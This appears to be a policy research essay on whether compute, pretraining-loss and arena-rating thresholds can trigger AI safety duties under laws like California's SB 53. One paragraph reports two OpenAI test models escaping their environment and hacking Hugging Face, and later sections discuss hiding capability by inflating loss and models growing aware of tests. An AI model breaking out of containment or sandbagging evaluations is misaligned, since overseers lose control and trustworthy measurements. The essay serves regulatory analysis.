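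In early 2025, Anthropic had already told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model either, but that it expected later models to be much bigger. Models below the line were still reaching the frontier nearly two years later. Kaplan attributes this to algorithms, which he describes as the main source of recent gains in capability. The estimates above are consistent with this. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, efficiency accounts for about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80%.

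Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53. As signed, the law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has the fullest set of duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN's post notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations.

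But it may not bring all of the company's models under the law. SB 53 also requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and it defines the safety incidents that developers must disclose largely in terms of frontier models. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would be well above the EU's threshold but would not meet SB 53's definition of a frontier model, however capable it was. Anthropic would still need a published safety framework, and could choose to apply it to every model, but the law would not require a release report for this one.

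The problem is worse if a company never trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer may stay at the frontier without a training run that large. Such a company would have no duties under SB 53 as signed, whatever its revenue and whatever its models could do. Nobody has yet identified a company in that position, but legislators should worry about this case most because the developer would have no other model that brought it within the law.

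Even when a law covers a company, it may not require the company to disclose an incident. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger any disclosure rule. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Neither article attributes this to the law's compute threshold. OpenAI has asked the state to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, which would help wherever the compute threshold was set.

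### Effective compute as a repair

AI companies anticipated the problem with raw compute and tried to correct for it in their first safety policies. They used effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by an efficiency factor:

E = C · A

A is how many times more compute an older baseline method would need to reach the same performance. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations with methods five times as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute, E, of 10^26. If A is accurate, better algorithms raise E just as more chips do, and the drift disappears.

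Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for new tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, that December, set the threshold at a twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's, in May 2024, set it at sixfold. If raw compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year. OpenAI would have had to test about every two and a half months, Anthropic every five and Google DeepMind every seven. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning, which suggests that neither expected effective compute to reflect all progress.

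A is hard to measure because nobody trains a frontier model a second time with outdated methods to see how much more compute it needs. Companies instead compare old and new methods in small runs and extrapolate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this can mislead because some improvements help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that measured the gain at the smaller scale would record a 10% rise in effective compute, although the true rise at the larger scale would be enough to set off Anthropic's fourfold trigger.

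A also depends on what the company chooses to measure. Ruiloba Portilla cites a tenfold gain for reasoning models on certain science and mathematics benchmarks, but the factor would differ for writing or hacking. To calculate a single A, a company has to pick a measure of performance, usually pretraining loss or a set of benchmarks. Effective compute has the same faults as that measure. It also loses much of what makes raw compute attractive, because a cloud provider can confirm how many operations a customer ran but not how efficient the customer's secret methods are. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

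All three companies have since dropped the fixed multiples from their policies. Google DeepMind removed its sixfold rule in February 2025 and now relies on its check for material changes. OpenAI dropped its twofold rule that April and tied testing to releases and to substantial advances in capability. Anthropic kept a fourfold rule until early 2026, when it replaced the multiple with "significantly more capable". These replacements are easier to apply to reasoning models, which can improve greatly with little extra compute. They also leave more to the company's judgement, and outsiders can no longer point to a multiple that a company exceeded without testing.

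### Lower lines, falling lines and rules for companies

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, 机器之心 reports. By October, a bill written by Anthropic with that figure was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later said the proposed threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

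Kaplan published his figures four days after those remarks, and they weaken the comparison. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are within a factor of ten of 10^25, and some may already be below it. Sacks's argument is stronger for the future, because more small companies will exceed any fixed compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most of them, but it would also miss a small company with a dangerous model.

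Lowering the compute threshold once would also help only briefly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it offsets a tenfold reduction in about 15 months. A threshold that falls automatically would keep pace, but legislators would need to choose the rate, and any error in it would compound. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold, for example if research shows that models just above it are harmless, or if society gets better at withstanding attacks. An automatic reduction ignores both. A safer rule would have the regulator test a few models just below the threshold each year and adjust it based on what they can do. This is slower and more expensive, but it measures changes in dangerous ability directly instead of inferring them from general benchmarks.

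The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, would rely much more heavily on compute. Its proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23, and would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22. The separate post-training limit improves on a single total because a developer could not stay within the rules by combining a small pretraining run with a large amount of reinforcement learning. But these are hard limits, so if a model the ban is meant to prevent can be trained below them, nobody stops it. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a run of 10^24 operations two years from now would achieve as much as a run of 3.6 × 10^25 does today.

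Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the August 2026 analysis as a MIRI fellow but not on the institute's behalf, concludes that training-compute thresholds are still workable because running a model for longer cannot fully replace training it. The analysis is less reassuring about models that generate training data for their successors, because cheaper inference makes large amounts of synthetic reasoning affordable. By its median estimate, the cost of running one set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year. Other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold to 32,000-fold, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. The training figures for most closed models are also outside estimates. Anthropic has now said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models, which makes it less certain how much inference is needed to match a given amount of training.

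Epoch AI suggests regulating companies instead of models to avoid arguments over what to count. A company's total computing budget includes the compute used for teacher models, synthetic data, reward models and failed experiments. It may also be a steadier guide than the size of any single training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though the size of one training run is less informative than it was. Anthropic already publishes a breakdown of its compute use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

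In November 2026 a California state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to AI that improves itself. A state agency would adjust the limits every quarter.

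A rule that applies to companies still needs a way to choose them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, counts this among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Choosing the "fastest-moving" companies requires some measure of progress, and a fixed list of five would miss a newcomer that distilled its model from someone else's. A regulator also can't tell from a company's total budget which of its models can build exploits. The regulator could use total compute and revenue to decide which companies must test, and require each of them to test every substantially new model for the dangerous ability itself, however little compute its training took. For companies outside that group, a compute threshold for individual models would still be a useful backstop, as long as the regulator keeps testing models below it.

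## Testing a limit based on pretraining loss

Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects at least some of the benefit of better algorithms, because a model trained with better methods usually predicts text better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers base shared limits on this measure. Twelve days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with figures showing how a simple limit on loss could have stopped a weaker model and allowed a stronger one.

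### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and note the probability it gives to "chocolate". Do the same for each token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

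L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e^L, so "loss" and "log-perplexity" are the same number.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

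A good predictor is also a good compressor. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best possible code uses about −log₂ p bits for something with probability p, so the three tokens in the example take 1, 2 and 3 bits. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested the old idea that learning to compress well leads to intelligence. They found a nearly linear relation between how well language models compressed text and their benchmark scores. They published this in early 2024, some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

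### Tokenizers and test texts

The formula averages over tokens, and developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Two models might predict a 3,000-character passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 600 for each. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 750 tokens, its loss is 0.80. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 1,000, its loss is 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model and pass the first, though neither is the better predictor.

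Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this problem on the day Pachocki's proposal came out. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit. Three people at OpenAI quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.20 for both models in the example, and dividing by bytes works for any language or for code.

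This correction doesn't address the choice of test text. Routine code is easier to predict than an original essay, and text that a model saw in training is easiest of all, so evaluators need text that developers kept out of the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The third party would also have to keep the text secret, or developers could train their models to predict it better or worse.

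### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers use many techniques, but most of them harness intelligence from one process: training a compressor on a very large body of data. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, perplexity can track progress toward them no matter how much of the research AI does.

OpenAI supported the argument with loss figures of a kind that companies rarely share. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had one of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are ordinary per-token losses, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

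Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about one half. He does not know what they will be and admits that developers may not be testing for them. By then, he also expects models to be more aware of tests and today's methods of checking their alignment to work less well. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

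The 0.68 to 0.70 window is a forecast, and Pachocki did not propose it as the limit. He also acknowledged four difficulties, which Larsen and colleagues list: losses are hard to compare across companies, they are detached from evaluations anyone can act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The second is serious for anyone writing a capability threshold, because a regulator who knows that a model's loss is 0.70 still can't tell whether the model can build an exploit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

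### How to read OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published data, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Other ways of fitting the trend give a rate four to ten times as fast after the acceleration.

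Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. According to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ord is concerned that newer models train on more code, so they would do better on a test made of code without having improved as much at everything else. Ivanov measured openly available models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and found that the three sets of results correlated strongly. This weakens Ord's objection but does not rule it out, because OpenAI's models and codebase may be unusual. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

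Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts text into longer tokens, the loss per token would rise and the curve would look flatter than it should around 2024, but this would not explain a sharp fall in 2026.

*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the steep part of the curve. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released a base model in March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. If the company was catching up, the steep part may not last, and extending it would be a poor way to schedule future limits.

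Whatever caused the break, ability did not closely follow the loss curve before or after it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. In 2026 loss began to fall faster, but two composite indexes, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's own, showed no corresponding break, according to a METR research note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, a skill that raises benchmark scores but is not reflected in a base model's loss. They present this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

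### Equal losses, unequal models

Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes Anthropic's own benchmarks and uses a different scale from the public index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

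| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. The spread is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

If regulators had forbidden developers to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 (0.876) would have broken the rule and o3 (0.902) would have complied, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

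Moving the limit would not have helped. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack o1's kind of reasoning training, and between them a drop of 0.028 in loss goes with a gain of 10 points. Someone who used those two models to set a limit that would stop any model scoring 149 would have put it at about 0.84, and o3 would have passed by a wide margin. A slope from two models is very rough, but it would have to be off by a factor of more than 20 for the limit to stop o3. In the earlier formula, c is the extra ability that a new training method adds at the same index reading, and reinforcement learning made c large.

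Epoch AI's public ECI provides an outside check on the AECI, which is Anthropic's own measure. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06 on the ECI, and the 90% intervals do not overlap. The gap is smaller than on the AECI, but o3 is clearly ahead on both.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do but not the most. A low loss is a good reason to test a model, because a strong base model usually becomes a strong finished one. But post-training can add a great deal, so a high loss is a poor reason to skip the tests. Loss can therefore be one screen among several, but it can't rule out a capability.

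### Gaming the measure

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured loss by changing the training setup or the evaluation format. Under a limit, they would want a higher loss, which is easier to arrange than a lower one. Ivanov, like Larsen and colleagues, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

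A less obvious version would also work. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 and almost perfectly predicts a symbol that makes up 2% of the test text. Its developer then trains it to give that symbol a probability of one in a million. Each occurrence now adds 13.8 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.28, to 0.98. On OpenAI's scale, the model would look about as weak as GPT-3.5.

An auditor would probably catch this, since the loss would be concentrated on one symbol. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and run a short extra round of training to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They worry more about cases where honest people could disagree about what counts as gaming. For good technical reasons, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or use data that happens to worsen ordinary prediction in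 a way that is hard to undo.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging performance on a known text would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. That may well be true of benchmarks, where a model can give wrong answers. Either way, publishing a loss figure would not be enough, because someone would also need to inspect how the developer produced it.

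### The push towards reinforcement learning

The third objection is that if the limit held, a developer that could not improve its base model would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Faisal says the likely result is smaller pretrained models with heavier post-training, which may be less safe because a model can learn to earn its rewards in ways its developer did not intend. According to oaoage, Kaplan concedes that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial and that no solid science of alignment exists yet. The objection is therefore a reason to watch for this effect, but it is too early to treat the effect as established.

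*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to another problem in Kaplan's reply. During a pause in pretraining, companies could keep looking for better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. If the limit later rose or a company broke the rule, the company could apply these methods all at once and return to something close to the original trend. Someone could also steal the methods. A regulator who watched only the loss of finished models would not see the overhang growing.

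Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, even one that covers only pretraining. They think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so they do not expect the limit to work as a safeguard for long. But they see the omission of post-training as a reason to add more rules, and they expect a first standard to make those rules easier to agree on. Their case depends on the limit being a first step, and it would be much weaker if companies or governments treated a compliant model as safe. Kaplan would rather track a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

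### How far models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's pairs show that models with the same loss can differ widely, but a few chosen pairs can't show how fast the difference grows. Ivanov, who did the work at the research group Aether, estimated this from openly available models. He took every reasoning model with a known base model and an ECI score, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for his machine. That left 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data ended, and normalised the results to remove the effect of the tokenizer. He then fitted a straight-line relation:

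ECI = a + b · (loss of the base model) + c · (release date of the finished model)

Here c is the number of ECI points that models gained each year while loss stayed the same. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Using Epoch AI's method, he found that the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c is 52% of their gain (interval 35% to 75%). The choice of test text made little difference to the estimate. Restricting the data to a single company's models changed it more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

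If the same relation held at the frontier, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this slowdown might still be worth having, and could even be the right amount. But models exactly at the limit would gain about 14 ECI points in two years, roughly what the open frontier gained in one, so the limit would have to become stricter every year to keep marking the same level of ability.

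Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in ECI scores (R² = 0.90). But the fit uses only 19 models, and newer models tend to have both lower losses and higher scores, which makes it hard to separate the effect of loss from that of time. The wide interval reflects some of that difficulty. As with a correlation, R² alone is not enough to set a trigger.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to the leading companies' closed models. Under a real limit, companies could improve their models only through post-training and longer answers, so they would move money and staff into both. Progress at a fixed loss could then be faster than 52%, or slower if further gains from post-training need better base models. Open-weight developers can also learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, an option that companies at the frontier don't have.

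The sample also leaves out the largest known jump, the gain from introducing reasoning, because every model in it is a reasoning model. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the AECI score of OpenAI's models rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. That is more than three times Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, although the scales differ. His rate describes steady improvement within one way of building models. A regulator relying on it would not have anticipated o1, and it may not cover the next change of that kind.

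### From general capability to dangerous abilities

Because the ECI and AECI are general indexes, Kaplan's pairs and Ivanov's regression show that loss has decoupled from general capability, but not whether, or how far, it has decoupled from a particular dangerous ability. The answer may differ between abilities. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge. An ability that depends mostly on obscure facts, as some kinds of help with biological weapons might, could therefore follow loss fairly closely. Building exploits may follow it less closely, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, which makes the task well suited to reinforcement learning. Both predictions are guesses that still need to be tested by measurement.

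Developers are in a good position to test a limit based on pretraining loss. All the models that a company builds from one base model share the same pretraining loss, so loss cannot explain any difference between them. An evaluator could give several of these models the same exploit-building test, with the same tools and computing budget, and measure how much the results vary. If one model passes and another fails, models with that loss can fall on either side of the threshold.

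The company can also apply one fixed post-training recipe to each new base model and test the resulting models for dangerous abilities. This would show how much those abilities increase with a given fall in loss, at least with that recipe. The company could do this before the new model's full post-training begins, when loss is one of the few measurements it has.

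## Testing a rating built from human preferences

People judge a finished model's answers, so a preference rating can reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The best-known ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

None of the laws and safety policies discussed earlier ties a duty to a preference rating. But people use ratings as informal evidence of which models are at the frontier, and a trigger as loose as Anthropic's "significantly more capable" allows that kind of evidence.

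### From votes to a rating

A visitor to the arena types a request and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor picks the better one, calls a tie or votes that both are bad, and only then learns the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described how the site turns these votes into a ranking. It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

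P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Equal ratings predict an even split of votes, a lead of 100 points predicts that the higher-rated model wins 64% of them, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. The arena fits the ratings to all the votes at once, counting a tie as half a win. It first used the Elo method, and people still call the ratings Elo scores.

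The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would not change any prediction. To keep the numbers comparable over time, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. But the mix of prompts still changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian could gain points over that period without changing. Ratings also depend on who votes, since *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that preferences differ significantly between demographic groups.

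The formula also assumes that one number per model is enough, which is not quite true of closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. That is a lead of about 105 rating points instead of 73. For a company comparing its new model with the last one, direct votes between the two are therefore a better measure of the change than the difference in their published ratings, which will tend to understate it.

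The share of "both are bad" votes does not give regulators an absolute measure of capability, because voters' standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed, and finds that the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Individual voters became stricter over time, but in 2024 they preferred the stronger model as often as before. Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, a lead of some 220 points. Anyone who relied on the share of "both are bad" votes would have missed this improvement, because it was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

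### Why a rare skill barely shows

Suppose two models tie on 95% of prompts, and the stronger one wins 90% of the votes on the hardest 5%. Its overall score is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.52,

which corresponds to a lead of 400 · log₁₀(0.52/0.48), or about 14 points. On the hardest prompts alone it would lead by 382. The overall lead depends mostly on how often visitors ask for the skill:

| Share of prompts that need the skill | Overall win rate | Lead in points |
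|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 5% | 52% | 14 |
| 0.5% | 50.2% | 1.4 |

If a company started full cyber testing at a rating of 1,450 and its current model had 1,430, a successor that improved this much on the hardest 5% of prompts would score about 1,444, too low to trigger the tests. Even if it won on all of those prompts, it would gain only 17 points. Singh and colleagues found the same gap between two identical copies of one model, which the arena rated 1,052 and 1,069.

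The example is simplified, but many real arena prompts cannot separate strong models. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that ties depend more on how easy or objective a question is than on the models' capability. Requests to build exploits are probably much rarer than one in twenty. When Singh and colleagues wrote, the arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, too few for a large codebase. If both models refuse a dangerous request, voters cannot tell whether either could have fulfilled it.

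One remedy is to rate models on harder prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes Arena Expert, a separate ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena Expert should show differences that don't appear in the main ranking, but a model could lead it because of strength in chemistry, law or any other subject experts ask about.

Ordinary voters can judge some technical work well, at least when they can run it. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers re-judged 470 code comparisons after running the programs. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. A rating based only on exploit-building tasks might therefore work if voters could run the exploits. But such a rating would be close to a direct test of the dangerous ability, and checking automatically whether each exploit worked would be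 simpler than collecting votes.

### Length and formatting

Ratings can also move a long way when ability does not. In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much of each model's rating came from the look of its answers. The method adds a term to the exponent of the Bradley–Terry formula for each difference in style between the two answers. For length, the difference is

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B),

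put on a standard scale. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. This means that an answer one standard deviation longer, relative to the answer it is compared with, gains the equivalent of about 43 rating points. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The arena has shown corrected ratings by default since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

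The correction is useful, but it can remove too much or too little. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that longer answers can be better, as when a model writes out its reasoning. The correction then takes away credit the answer deserved. It can also adjust only for features somebody thought to measure, and the effects of those features vary between groups of voters. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two small arenas run within about two weeks of each other in October 2026. The estimated effect of length rose from 0.17 in the first to 0.39 in the second, while that of bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The first arena's estimates were imprecise, so some of this change may be noise.

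### Private variants and selective reporting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed critique of the arena. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model in the arena and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

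Picking the best of several ratings raises the published number even if the versions are identical, because chance affects each rating. In the test with two identical models, the 95% intervals were roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above its true rating on average. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them.

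LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It says that any provider may test several versions, and that the intervals for the two identical models overlap. It estimates that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. The original paper's simulations are a weak guide to the size of the effect, because its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants while its main text gives about 50 points from 20. For companies that test more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

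LMArena is probably right that fresh votes remove the luck. Its argument that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements" is weaker when applied to a safety threshold, because new votes will confirm that people prefer the chosen version even if the company chose it for its friendlier manner.

Another experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that such gains may not extend to other tests. The researchers trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the arena. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. If human votes had produced the same win rates, the gain from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 rating points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objects that an AI model, not people,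 judged Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't establish what would happen on the live site.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" in an announcement that Willison quotes. The version people could download was different.

After users raised questions, the arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the arena said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced policy changes. The arena then rated the public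 version, which placed below older models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews.

Willison also quotes a later interview in which Mark Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". A regulator who took the 1417 rating as a sign of frontier ability would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model Meta released.

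Meta wanted a high score, but a developer trying to stay below a safety trigger could get a low one by making the model's answers short and plain. The developer would lose some good publicity, which would deter a company that sells a chatbot but wouldn't matter for a model used only inside the company. LMArena's policy is also to publish results only for publicly available models.

### Ratings and benchmarks in 2026

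*RSI Arena* provides the best recent evidence on what ratings track. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. People then voted on the assistants in blind comparisons, and each agent had three more days to improve its model using the votes.

In the first round, human ratings and progress on 12 benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. WildBench, on which an AI model grades chat answers, matched the human ratings most closely, at 0.95. AIME, a 2026 mathematics contest, had a correlation of only 0.10. The model with the best AIME score ranked eighth of ten in the human ratings, partly because it often used up its token limit on reasoning and then gave a short or forced answer.

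After the second round, the correlation between style-corrected ratings and benchmark progress was 0.30. The correlation between changes in the two measures from one round to the next was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from no relation with ten models. The agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised its model's style-corrected rating by 172 points relative to a fixed reference, but the model's benchmark progress rose by 4 percentage points. The model's typical answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508. Its first answers were often too short to be much use, so voters may well have been right to prefer the new ones, but their preference was not evidence of a comparable gain in mathematics, coding or knowledge.

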